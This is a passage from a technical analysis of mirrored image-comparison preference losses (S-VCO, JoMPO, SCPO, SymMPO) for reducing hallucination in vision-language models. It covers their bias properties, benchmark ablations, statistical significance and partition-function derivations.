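The convexity argument needs a separate logistic loss for each comparison. Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues all use separate losses, and Deng and colleagues write the mirrored image losses in the same way. Another option is to add the two margins first and put the sum inside one sigmoid:

L = −log σ( (d + u) + (d − u) ) = −log σ(2d)

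The bias no longer appears in the loss, so learning it does not lower the loss. But if the bias arises for some other reason, the loss does nothing to remove it.

Suppose that d is 2 and u is 10. The margins are then 12 and −8, so the model ranks the answers correctly for one image and very wrongly for the other. The single-sigmoid loss is 0.018, the same as it would be with no bias, whereas the two separate losses add up to 8.0. Separate losses also focus training on the comparison the model gets wrong. The gradient with respect to a margin z has size σ(−z), which is close to zero for the margin of 12 and close to one for the margin of −8. The single-sigmoid loss gives both margins the same small gradient, because it depends only on their sum, which is already 4.

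The mirrored comparison matters most when other terms in the loss create a bias. If a developer combines a single-sigmoid loss with ordinary DPO, the DPO term still favours a larger u and nothing counteracts this. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the single-sigmoid form for text-only models.

### Biases that remain after mirroring

Before training, every reward is zero, so a symmetric loss is already at its minimum with respect to u and v, even if the starting model is strongly biased toward one answer.

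For example, suppose the reference model's log-probability for "two flowers" is 3 higher than for "one flower" with either image, and β is 0.1. Training raises d to 0.2 without changing u, which makes both margins positive and lowers the symmetric loss from 1.39 to 1.20. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a log-probability change of 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the lead of "two flowers" grows from 3 to 5 with the right image and shrinks from 3 to 1 with the wrong one. The model still gives "two flowers" the higher probability for both images. It ranks the answers correctly for both only once d passes 0.3, because the match term then outweighs the inherited preference, which is still present.

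A symmetric loss on plain log-probabilities, with no reference model, would work against the whole preference rather than just the change. It would also reduce useful preferences, including the clinical knowledge that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues wanted to preserve.

The symmetric loss pushes less against a bias as the match gap d grows. A bias of 2 adds 0.87 to the loss when d is zero, 0.46 when d is 2 and only 0.04 when d is 5. In principle, the loss can approach zero while u stays at 2, as long as d keeps growing. That pair is then ranked correctly despite the bias, but the same bias may carry over to a harder image, where the match gap is only 1, and decide the answer there. Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the squared difference between the two margins, which is proportional to u² and doesn't weaken as d grows.

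**Limits on an input-only bias.** An input-only bias can affect only some responses, because the probabilities of all responses to an image must add up to one. For the rewards, this means:

Σ over all y of π_ref(y | m, x) · exp( r(m, y) / β ) = 1

How much this limits the bias depends on the type of answer. Suppose "two flowers" and "one flower" are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives them the same probabilities for both images. If d is zero, the trained model must also give the same probabilities for both images, so v must be zero and a pure image preference is impossible. With long descriptions, the texts in the training data are a tiny share of everything the model could write, so other text can take up the shifted probability. The input-only bias is therefore mainly a concern for captions and other free-form answers. NaturalBench's questions have two possible answers,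 so the comparison between mirrored rows and columns provides little evidence of how well either loss would control an image preference in captions.

### Balancing winners and losers across a dataset

A dataset can cancel some biases even if no single pair has a mirror. Suppose that in a share p of the pairs an unedited photograph beats an edited one, and in the remaining pairs the edited one wins because the response describes it. Each pair appears in only one comparison. If a model gives every unedited photograph a lead of u, and the match gap is about the same in all pairs, the average loss is

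L = −p log σ(d + u) − (1 − p) log σ(d − u)

When p is one half, this loss is half of the symmetric loss and is again lowest at u = 0. When unedited photographs always win, the loss keeps falling as u grows. Between these extremes, a limited bias lowers the loss. When d = 0, the best value of u is log [ p / (1 − p) ], which is 2.2 if unedited photographs win 90% of the time and 0.4 if they win 60% of the time.

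A developer could therefore choose at random which image wins in each pair. This takes half as many comparisons as full mirroring and needs a correct response for only one of the two images. But it protects only against preferences that apply across the dataset. A large model can still memorise which image won in each pair. In a mirrored pair, each image wins once and loses once, so memorising the image alone doesn't help.

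Balancing image data in this way predates DPO. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) applied it to VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The questions were often easy to answer without seeing the photograph. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. One reason was that people had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

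For each question, a worker looked at 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, is structured like mirrored rows, because each answer is right for one image and wrong for the other. The pairing is incomplete, since workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer was the same for both images.

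Goyal and colleagues explain why balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough. "Yes" was right for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock", and "no" was right for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". A dataset could contain as many "yes" answers as "no" answers and still allow a model to guess from the opening words. Likewise, roles in preference data need to balance within every group of prompts that the model can recognise. Mirrored pairs satisfy this condition automatically because both comparisons have the same prompt.

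A model that saw only the questions scored 48.2% on the original data and 41.4% on the balanced data. It can get at most one answer right when two images require different answers to the same question, so 41.4% is still high. MCB, then a leading model that used images, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Retraining it on a balanced set of about the original size recovered part of that drop, raising its score to 56.1%. These classifiers were trained on correct answers with no reference model, so the balanced data worked against their whole answer preference, not only against changes to it.

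Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did something similar with text in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. Words unrelated to the verdict stayed in place, so each appeared once in a positive review and once in a negative one. In the original reviews, "horror" had predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. These associations disappeared when the original and rewritten reviews were combined.

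A simple word-based classifier (a support vector machine) trained on 3,400 original reviews correctly classified 85.1% of original reviews and 54.3% of revised ones. The same classifier trained on 3,400 reviews of both kinds scored 83.7% and 87.3%. Part of the gain on revised reviews may come from learning the workers' editing style. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence that the classifiers had learned more about sentiment itself. Training on the combined data raised the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

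The same paper tested balancing on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers rewrote the premises so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. A model that read only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs. When the same number of training pairs included rewritten ones, it scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. The remaining advantage came mainly from the original pairs, since training on rewritten pairs alone gave a score of 32.4%.

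Balancing the labels did not remove the traces of editing, and BERT could distinguish original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. Revised reviews were as often positive as negative, so these traces alone did not predict the verdict. They could help predict it when combined with another clue, such as the word "horror", which suggests a negative verdict in an original review and a positive one in a revised review. In the reward split, a shortcut that depends on such a combination belongs to the match term, so mirroring does not penalise it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise warns that altered examples can introduce new misleading correlations, such as when an automatic method swaps keywords from an incomplete list.

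When each mirrored comparison has its own logistic loss, the two comparisons can go in different training batches. The total loss is the sum of the separate losses, so the gradient is the same on average. Training on mirrored rows is then ordinary DPO on a larger dataset. A loss that applies a single sigmoid to both comparisons, or penalizes the difference between their margins, has to be computed on both together.

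Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that shuffling paired examples wastes information, because the difference between the two inputs indicates which change should alter the answer. They added a loss that aligns the gradient of the model's output with that difference. On a VQA test set where the usual answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 46.0% with the paired examples added as ordinary data to 46.8% with the new loss. With a weaker model trained only on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.7%.

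## What happened when image comparisons were mirrored?

Three research groups have trained vision-language models on mirrored image comparisons and then repeated the training without them. Scores were usually worse without the mirrored comparisons, but many of the differences were small, and in every case the researchers also removed other training signal.

Wu and colleagues call their method S-VCO, and Kim and Yoon call theirs JoMPO. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) added S-VCO's loss to a pair of one-sided comparisons to make SCPO, which they describe in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*.

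### Comparing both images with no image

Whereas mDPO compares the two images directly, S-VCO compares each of them with a no-image condition. Let N be the reward for "two flowers" in that condition:

N = β log [ π("two flowers" | x) / π_ref("two flowers" | x) ]

A and C still stand for the rewards for "two flowers" with the matching image and with the contradictory image. The loss for this response has two terms:

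L_attend = −log σ( A − N )

L_reject = −log σ( N − C )

The attend term ranks the matching image above no image, and the reject term ranks no image above the contradictory image. The mirrored half of the loss does the same for "one flower", whose reward with no image is N′:

L_mirror = −log σ( D − N′ ) − log σ( N′ − B )

Wu and colleagues add the two halves together. Their formula allows the attend and reject terms to have different β values, but they set both to 0.1.

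The no-image condition introduces a new possible bias, because a model could learn to make its responses more probable whenever it receives any image at all. Let w be the size of this bias, measured as the average of A and C minus N. With the match gap d and the image preference v from the previous section, the two margins for "two flowers" are

A − N = (d + v)/2 + w

N − C = (d + v)/2 − w

The bias w raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount. Because the logistic loss is convex, the sum of the two terms is lowest when w is zero, whatever d + v is. The attend and reject terms therefore cancel a preference for any image over no image, even without a mirror. This depends on the equal weights, because if β were twice as large in the attend term, the push towards favouring images would start out twice as strong as the push against it.

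The preference for one image over the other is a different matter. In both margins v has a plus sign, so nothing in this half of the loss opposes it. Its sign changes in the mirrored half, where w′ is the any-image bias for "one flower":

D − N′ = (d − v)/2 + w′

N′ − B = (d − v)/2 − w′

The table gives the loss for a model that has learned only one thing.

| What the model has learned | One-sided loss | Symmetric loss |
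|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| To favour any image over none (w = w′ = 4) | 4.04 | 8.07 |
| To favour the winning image over the other (v = 8) | 0.04 | 8.07 |
| To match images with answers (d = 8) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

A model that matches images with answers and one that merely favours the winning image have the same one-sided loss, but the symmetric loss is over 100 times higher for the second. Neither loss contains the response-only bias u.

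JoMPO ranks the same three conditions with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The matching image has to win a three-way choice, and then no image has to win against the contradictory image. For "two flowers" the loss is

L_rank = log( 1 + e^(N − A) + e^(C − A) ) + log( 1 + e^(C − N) )

The second logarithm is identical to S-VCO's reject term. The first is the attend term with e^(C − A) added, which compares the two images directly. This addition makes the loss slightly favour no image. For a given d + v, the loss is lowest at w = −½ log( 1 + e^(−(d + v)) ), which is about −0.35 when d + v is zero and approaches zero as the gap between the two images grows. JoMPO penalises v by mirroring the ranking, and penalises u by including a DPO comparison for each image.

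SCPO gives the mirrored comparisons less weight:

L = −log σ( A − B ) − log σ( A − C ) + 0.2 × L_S-VCO

The first two terms are one-sided, and each has five times the weight of any single term in the S-VCO part. If the model has learned nothing about matching (d = 0), the sum of the image terms is lowest when v is about 2.2. SCPO's mirroring therefore limits an image preference but does not remove it. Nothing in the loss opposes a response-only bias, because A − B has no mirrored counterpart.

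### Scores with and without the mirror

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, using a dataset they called MVC, which has about 11,000 pairs of similar images with a matching response for each image. For comparison, they also used the 10,000 ordinary preference pairs from the mDPO experiments. The last column below is the average percentage change over the untrained model, across nine scores from eight benchmarks.

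| Training | Data | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on both image-response pairs | MVC | −1.96% |
| DPO | Ordinary pairs | −0.11% |
| mDPO | Ordinary pairs | +1.88% |
| mDPO | MVC | +4.67% |
| DPO | MVC | +4.70% |
| One-sided S-VCO | MVC | +5.98% |
| S-VCO | MVC | +8.59% |

The data made the largest difference. DPO gained 4.8 points when Wu and colleagues replaced the ordinary pairs with MVC. Changing the loss from DPO to one-sided S-VCO added 1.3 points, and including the mirrored half of the loss added another 2.6. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, where S-VCO improved the average by 12.17% and DPO on the same data improved it by 7.54%. They didn't test the one-sided loss on that model.

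The individual scores show where the mirror helped. A lower hallucination rate is better, and for all other scores higher is better.

| Benchmark | Before training | One-sided S-VCO | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 46% | 39% | 35% |
| MMHalBench score | 2.74 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| CVBench | 67.6 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| MMVP | 69.0 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| RealworldQA | 57.5 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
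| MMVet | 41.01 | 42.61 | 44.04 |
| LLaVABench | 74.5 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.62 | 59.87 | 60.26 |
| ScienceQA | 74.77 | 74.44 | 73.87 |

The symmetric loss did better on everything except ScienceQA. ScienceQA scores barely depend on the images, so that exception is little evidence about image use. It is also unclear whether mirroring caused the drop, since one-sided DPO on MVC scored slightly lower than the symmetric loss, at 73.8. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, S-VCO had the highest ScienceQA score of any method in the comparison.

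MMHalBench counts twice in the average, once for its score and once for its hallucination rate. These two numbers account for more than half of the symmetric loss's advantage over the one-sided loss. Without them, the average gain over the untrained model is about 3.5% for the one-sided loss and 5.0% for the symmetric loss.

Paired accuracy could have made the MMVP results more informative. The benchmark has 300 questions in 150 pairs, but Wu and colleagues probably scored each question separately, since no whole number of correct pairs out of 150 gives the reported 71.7%.

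Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 5,000 pairs of similar images, a dataset they called VTC. They compared JoMPO with DPO and with what they called MPO, a combination of DPO and a one-sided image loss. The losing images for MPO were crops. The table gives hallucination rates.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | MMHalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B before training | 55.7% | 34.7% | 61% |
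| DPO | 28.3% | 26.8% | 52% |
| MPO | 26.0% | 23.0% | 50% |
| JoMPO | 12.3% | 20.8% | 43% |

JoMPO had the lowest rate on all three benchmarks, and the model mentioned nearly as many of the objects in AMBER's images as it did after DPO (58.9% against 59.0%). However, the comparison with the original model overstates the effect of the loss, because Kim and Yoon first gave the model two epochs (passes through the data) of supervised training. They don't report results for the model after that stage alone.

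The advantage was less consistent on other models. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, MPO had a slightly lower AMBER hallucination rate than JoMPO (23.4% versus 24.1%), but it also covered fewer objects. On Qwen2-VL-7B, JoMPO reduced the AMBER hallucination rate from 54.5% to 23.5%, but object coverage also fell, from 72.1% to 62.0%, so part of the improvement may come from less complete descriptions.

JoMPO differs from MPO in its images, its ranking and its mirrored comparisons. Kim and Yoon removed these parts one at a time and together to separate their effects.

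| Version of JoMPO | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 20.8% | 43% | 2.77 |
| Without symmetry | 21.3% | 49% | 2.55 |
| Without ranking | 24.0% | 47% | 2.61 |
| Without either | 25.5% | 53% | 2.36 |

On AMBER, removing symmetry raised the hallucination rate by 0.5 points, while removing the ranking raised it by 3.2. Symmetry made a larger difference when the ranking was absent, reducing the rate from 25.5% to 24.0%. On MMHalBench, symmetry mattered more than the ranking. Removing symmetry raised the rate by six points, while removing the ranking raised it by four.

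Kim and Yoon don't write out the loss for each version, which makes the table harder to interpret. In the version "without ranking", they probably replaced the three-way ranking with a simpler comparison. They can't have removed every image comparison, because another row in their results is for a version without ranking or text, which would then have had no loss at all. The table also leaves out Object HalBench, where JoMPO had its largest lead over the other methods, so we can't tell from it how much of that lead came from the mirror.

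Li and colleagues tested the parts of SCPO on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, which had an Object HalBench hallucination rate of 12.0% and an MMHalBench rate of 43% before training.

| Parts of the SCPO loss | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response comparison only | 10.67% | 53.13% | 2.55 |
| Response and image comparisons | 7.33% | 45.83% | 2.80 |
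| S-VCO part only | 9.33% | 34.38% | 2.82 |
| All three | 7.00% | 32.29% | 3.16 |

The MMHalBench results are the strongest evidence for mirroring in the three papers. Both versions without the S-VCO part left the model hallucinating more than before training, while both versions with it reduced the rate. But on Object HalBench, adding the S-VCO part to the other two comparisons made almost no difference.

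Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the S-VCO part from 0.1 to 0.3 and found very little change on AMBER, where accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed between 85.2% and 85.4%. They didn't test a weight of zero, so these results don't show how much the S-VCO part contributes.

Some of SCPO's data may be unsuitable for mirrored comparisons. The first 5,000 training pairs come mainly from RLHF-V, a set of human corrections to hallucinated answers, and Li and colleagues describe many of the losing images as simple alterations of the originals. The mirrored half of the loss treats the rejected answer as correct for the altered image. If that answer is still the original hallucination, the loss rewards an answer that describes neither image. The paper doesn't explain how the pairs avoid this problem.

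### How much could chance explain?

MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so the hallucination rates of 39% and 35% in Wu and colleagues' experiment correspond to 37 and 34 hallucinated answers.

A sign test gives a rough idea of whether chance could explain such a difference. It uses only the questions on which one model hallucinated and the other did not, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. In the best case for S-VCO, three answers improved and none got worse. A coin would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. If other answers changed in both directions, the evidence would be weaker.

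| Experiment | Hallucinated answers without the tested part | With it | Coin-toss probability in the most favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-VCO, mirrored half | 37 | 34 | 25% |
| JoMPO, symmetry | 47 | 41 | 3% |
| SCPO, S-VCO part | 44 | 31 | 0.02% |

The most favourable case is unlikely, since changing the loss usually makes some answers worse. If seven of JoMPO's answers improved and one got worse, the probability would rise from 3% to 7%. SCPO's difference is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because the probability would be only about 2% even if 20 answers improved and seven got worse.

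On the larger benchmarks, the effect of symmetry looks small. AMBER's image-description test has 1,004 images, so JoMPO's 0.5-point difference amounts to about five descriptions. SCPO's two rates on Object HalBench, 7.33% and 7.00% of 300 responses, differ by one response.

These calculations cover only the choice of questions. Training also has random elements, such as the order of the examples, and two runs with the same loss can produce models with different scores. None of the three papers reports repeated training runs for these comparisons, so there is no direct measure of this variation. Other results suggest that it could be large compared with the effect of the mirror:

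- With JoMPO, a third epoch of training raised the AMBER hallucination rate from 20.8% to 22.4%. That is about three times the change from removing symmetry.
- With SCPO on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the final stage of training raised the MMHalBench hallucination rate from 39% to 46%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same stage lowered the rate from 48% to 44%, but the average score also got worse, falling from 2.73 to 2.47.
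- Without SCPO's ordering of the data from easy to hard, or its updates to the reference model between stages, the MMHalBench rate was 41.67% instead of 32.29%. The loss was the same in both cases.

Another problem is that Wu and colleagues used the benchmarks themselves to choose which copy of each model to report. They saved a copy every 31 steps, or about 22 over two epochs, and reported the one with the best average score. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favour S-VCO. But the best of 22 uncertain scores tends to be too high, and this error can widen or narrow the gap between two methods.

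Kim and Yoon likewise chose a β of 0.05 and two epochs because these settings gave the lowest hallucination rates for the full JoMPO loss. They report no separate search for the version without symmetry. Since removing the mirrored terms also reduces the total size of the loss, different settings might have suited that version better.

### One-sided losses on the same data

Deng and colleagues retrained several methods on the same two datasets, providing an independent check on the original research groups' work. The second images came from a text-to-image generator in one dataset and were careful local edits of the original photographs in the other. Each number below is an average over five benchmarks. SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, mirrors the response comparisons.

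| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision, generated images | LLaVA-OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |

mDPO's image comparison is one-sided, yet mDPO beat S-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with both datasets. This is the model on which Wu and colleagues had found S-VCO well ahead. On LLaVA-OneVision, S-VCO had a small lead. HallusionBench's question accuracy followed a similar pattern on the generated images. mDPO scored 31.43% and S-VCO 28.79% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and both scored 36.94% on LLaVA-OneVision.

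Comparing S-VCO with mDPO doesn't isolate the effect of mirroring, because only mDPO has an anchor term. S-VCO's loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it doesn't prevent the likelihood displacement that mDPO's anchor counteracts.

Deng and colleagues' own method also uses anchors, and removing them reduced its average score from 63.35 to 61.15. That 2.2-point drop is larger than any gap between mDPO and S-VCO in the table, so S-VCO might have matched or beaten mDPO if it had used an anchor.

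Deng and colleagues also changed the methods to make the comparison fairer. They first fine-tuned every model on the preference data, and they added a response-side loss for the edited words to all methods trained on edited images. Their version of SymMPO left out a DPO term that needs extra rejected responses. The results therefore apply to adapted versions of S-VCO and SymMPO, and a weaker result for S-VCO doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' comparison with and without the mirror.

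A one-sided loss can also work well when the data would have allowed mirrored comparisons. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of charts by changing the plotting code so that the same question, such as which of two bars is higher, had a different answer. Each chart had its own correct answer, but the main method, ChartCF, always treated the original chart and its answer as preferred. It combined ordinary DPO with a one-sided image comparison.

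Training on 4,000 pairs raised the average score of all three models tested on CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. InternVL3.5-8B went from 68.00 to 72.84, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 61.36 to 68.94, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 73.62 to 75.36. The plotting code probably helped because it draws both charts the same way, so the losing chart has no editing marks that a model could use to recognise it.

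### Experiments that would isolate the mirror

Removing the mirrored half of S-VCO halves the number of comparisons for each pair of images. It also removes every comparison that uses the second response, so the one-sided model learned from about 10,900 responses and the symmetric model from about 21,800. The symmetric model's extra 2.6 points could come from cancelling an image preference, from training on more comparisons and responses, or from both.

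Wu and colleagues' supervised training run helps answer part of this question. It used both images and both responses, but taught the model only to reproduce each response given its image. The model's average score fell 1.96% from where it started, perhaps because the responses in MVC are short. Seeing the second response is therefore not enough to explain S-VCO's gain. But because this training made the model worse, we can learn little from it about how much extra comparisons help a loss that already works.

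Removing the S-VCO part of SCPO removes all comparisons with no image as well as the mirrored comparisons. Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects by keeping the attend and reject terms for the first response and removing only those for the second. Kim and Yoon did remove the no-image comparisons alone, in a version of JoMPO without ranking. The AMBER hallucination rate changed from 24.0% to 23.7%, and the MMHalBench rate from 47% to 49%. The no-image comparisons therefore seem to have had little effect in JoMPO, but this may not hold for SCPO, which used different data and a different model.

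One missing control is a one-sided run with as many comparisons as the symmetric run. Researchers could train on the one-sided loss for four epochs instead of two. This would equalise the amount of computation, although repeating the same comparisons might lead to overfitting. Alternatively, they could use twice as many image pairs. Wu and colleagues selected MVC from two collections that contain about 128,000 pairs, so more data was available, but it would have needed the same filtering.

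Another control is a one-sided loss with balanced roles, which randomly chooses which image and response win in each pair. It takes the same compute as the original one-sided loss but does not reward a general preference for unedited images. If balanced roles produced most of S-VCO's gain, the gain would probably come from removing that preference. If they made no difference and a longer one-sided run did as well as S-VCO, the gain would more likely come from the additional signal.

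Balancing the roles changes which responses the model sees, since half of the winning responses now describe the second image. Swapping all the roles in the second epoch would reduce this problem. Each pair would then appear in both directions, and the total number of comparisons would be the same as in two epochs of one-sided training.

MVC can also help test whether models learn to recognise edited images. About a quarter of its pairs differ in the position of objects, and Wu and colleagues did not use image synthesis for these. If editing marks cause the problem, mirroring should help less when a model trains only on these pairs.

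Benchmark scores would still be indirect evidence. Researchers could compute the four rewards A, B, C and D for held-out image pairs and use them to calculate the match gap d and the image preference v. Wu and colleagues already measured the probabilities of captions with matching, contradictory and missing images, but reported results only for the model before training. Repeating the measurement after one-sided and symmetric training would show whether mirroring reduced v, increased d, or both.

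## Is comparing images under one response mathematically sound?

The usual image loss does not follow from DPO, because DPO's derivation requires both sides of a comparison to have the same input. Liu and colleagues made this objection at NeurIPS 2025 and built SymMPO to avoid it. Their algebra is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the image loss is bad. The loss can be justified in other ways, and nobody has measured the effect of the term it omits on its own.

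### The term that does not cancel

Take two images m and m′, one prompt x, and a response y that describes m. The partition function Z in DPO's implicit reward depends on the image, so the difference between the two rewards is

r(m, x, y) − r(m′, x, y) = z + c

z = β log [ π(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ] − β log [ π(y | m′, x) / π_ref(y | m′, x) ]

c = β log Z(m, x) − β log Z(m′, x)

DPO's derivation therefore gives the loss −log σ(z + c), but mDPO and similar methods use −log σ(z).

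In an appendix, Liu and colleagues work out what the omission does to training. They treat Z as independent of the trained model's parameters, so c is a constant and only z has a gradient:

∇[ −log σ(z + c) ] = −σ( −(z + c) ) ∇z

∇[ −log σ(z) ] = −σ(−z) ∇z

For any one pair, both gradients point in the same direction, and the offset c changes only the pair's weight. At the start of training z is zero, so every pair has weight 0.5 under the usual loss. With the offset included, the weight would be 0.12 if c = 2 and 0.88 if c = −2. Liu and colleagues interpret c as the difference in overall response quality between the two images. They argue that without it, a model attends too much to images with little information and reasons too little about complex ones. They don't estimate c for any real pair, so the size of the error is unknown.

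Restoring the offset c would not stop a one-sided loss from rewarding a learned bias. In the flower table, z = d + v, where d is the match gap and v is the image preference. The corrected loss −log σ(d + v + c) still falls as v grows, so a model could lower it by favouring the winning image everywhere.

### The offset in a mirrored image loss

Deng and colleagues extend the objection to symmetric image losses such as S-VCO. They describe the leftover term as an "uncontrollable offset" that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training sample. In a mirrored pair, however, the two shifts are related. The other image wins the second comparison, so its offset has the opposite sign:

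L = −log σ( d + v + c ) − log σ( d − v − c )

The two margins add up to 2d because c cancels, so the objection doesn't apply to a loss that puts this sum inside a single sigmoid. If the loss uses two separate sigmoids, c still shifts each half. For example, if d and v are zero and c is 2, the margins are 2 and −2, and the two halves have weights of 0.12 and 0.88 instead of 0.5 each.

The offset appears only in combination with v. For any fixed d, the corrected loss is lowest at v = −c and the usual loss at v = 0, and both have the same minimum, −2 log σ(d). Leaving out the offset therefore changes which image preference counts as neutral, but it doesn't reward a model for matching images with the wrong answers. S-VCO also compares each image with no image, which brings in a third partition function, but its four offsets still sum to zero.

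### Setting the partition function to one

The two papers disagree about what Z is. Liu and colleagues hold it constant during training, whereas Deng and colleagues call it policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the trained model. Substituting the implicit reward into the definition of Z shows why both views are possible:

Z(m, x) = Σ over all y of π_ref(y | m, x) · [ π(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ] · Z(m, x) = Z(m, x)

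The probabilities π(y | m, x) add up to one, so the equation holds for any positive value of Z, and the trained model alone does not determine Z. We can therefore set Z to one for every image. This makes every offset zero and turns the usual image loss into an exact Bradley-Terry model of the remaining reward.

The original DPO paper proves that this choice loses no generality for text. Every reward function has an equivalent version with Z equal to one, which ranks responses to the same prompt in the same way and leads to the same trained model. The proof does not cover comparisons between inputs. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to image m leaves response-side comparisons unchanged but raises m's margin over m′ by 5.

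Setting Z to one is therefore an extra assumption, roughly that no image earns more reward than another across the responses the reference model would write. That seems reasonable when the aim is to teach a model which response fits which image. It would be less reasonable if people had rated image-response pairs and preferred sharp photographs to blurred ones. But most image losses use no ratings, only a fixed rule that the original photograph beats the altered one, so there is no human reward from which the loss could deviate.

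The loss also has a justification that doesn't involve DPO. Suppose someone wrote y about one of the two images, and each was equally likely. According to the model, the probability that it was m is

π(y | m, x) / [ π(y | m, x) + π(y | m′, x) ] = σ( log π(y | m, x) − log π(y | m′, x) )

With β = 1 and no reference model, the image loss is the ordinary log loss for guessing which image a response describes. Adding the reference model makes the loss depend on how much training has improved that guess. The probabilities in the formula are already normalised, so no partition function is missing.

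A different defence comes from Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*. Their method, Image-DPO, compares an original image with a blurred, pixelated or edited copy under the same question and answer. They state that its loss is an upper bound on the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The argument uses Jensen's inequality, the same property of convex curves that makes mirroring work. Applied to the corrected image loss, it gives

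−log σ(z + c) ≤ ½ [ −log σ(2z) ] + ½ [ −log σ(2c) ]

If c is constant, training can lower the right-hand side only by lowering an image loss that has no offset. But the bound can be loose. With z = 4 and c = −4, the left-hand side is 0.69 and the right-hand side is 4.00, so a low value on one side doesn't guarantee a low value on the other. The inequality above is for the usual version of the loss, which has logarithms around the probability ratios, but the formula that Luo and colleagues print leaves them out.

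### How SymMPO avoids the offset

SymMPO never compares two images directly. Its pair loss consists of the mirrored rows of the flower table, with y′ as the response that describes m′:

L_pair = −log σ( r(m, x, y) − r(m, x, y′) ) − log σ( r(m′, x, y′) − r(m′, x, y) )

Z(m, x) cancels in the first comparison and Z(m′, x) in the second.

Liu and colleagues' other reason for preferring rows has the clearer practical consequence. An image comparison never shows the model which of two answers is better for a given image, although the model has to make that choice in use. The reward split supports this objection, since a model can get both columns right and still answer "two flowers" for both images.

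The next part of the loss keeps the two margins similar in size. With A to D again standing for the log-ratio rewards in the flower table, the penalty is

L_margin = [ (A − B)/β − (D − C)/β ]²

The margins are d + u and d − u, so their difference is 2u and

L_margin = 4u² / β²

The margin penalty is thus a squared penalty on response-only bias. Liu and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.0001, but they also set β to 0.1, so it adds 0.04u² to the total loss. The pair loss has a weight of 0.5. The table shows how much a bias of 2 adds to each weighted term.

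| Match gap d | Added to pair loss | Added to margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Early in training, the pair loss counteracts the bias more than the penalty does. Once the model separates the answers well, the penalty has the larger effect.

Liu and colleagues justify the penalty by pointing out that m and m′ are nearly identical, but equal margins are not always right. Suppose y is "two red flowers" and y′ is "some flowers", which is true of both images. The margin should be large for the image where "two red flowers" is false and smaller for the image where both answers are true. The penalty would still push the two margins together.

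The last part applies mDPO's anchor to both images, with δ again set to zero:

L_anchor = −log σ( A − δ ) − log σ( D − δ )

The whole objective is

L = L_DPO + 0.5 L_pair + 0.0001 L_margin + L_anchor

where L_DPO is an ordinary comparison between y and a separate rejected response.

If A has to be DPO's full reward, the anchor omits a partition function, just as the image loss does. It compares a single reward with a fixed number, so there is no second reward to cancel β log Z. We can defend the anchor as a direct limit on how far a probability may fall, without deriving it from DPO, but then we shouldn't require the image loss to be derived from DPO either.

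### SymMPO against DPO and mDPO

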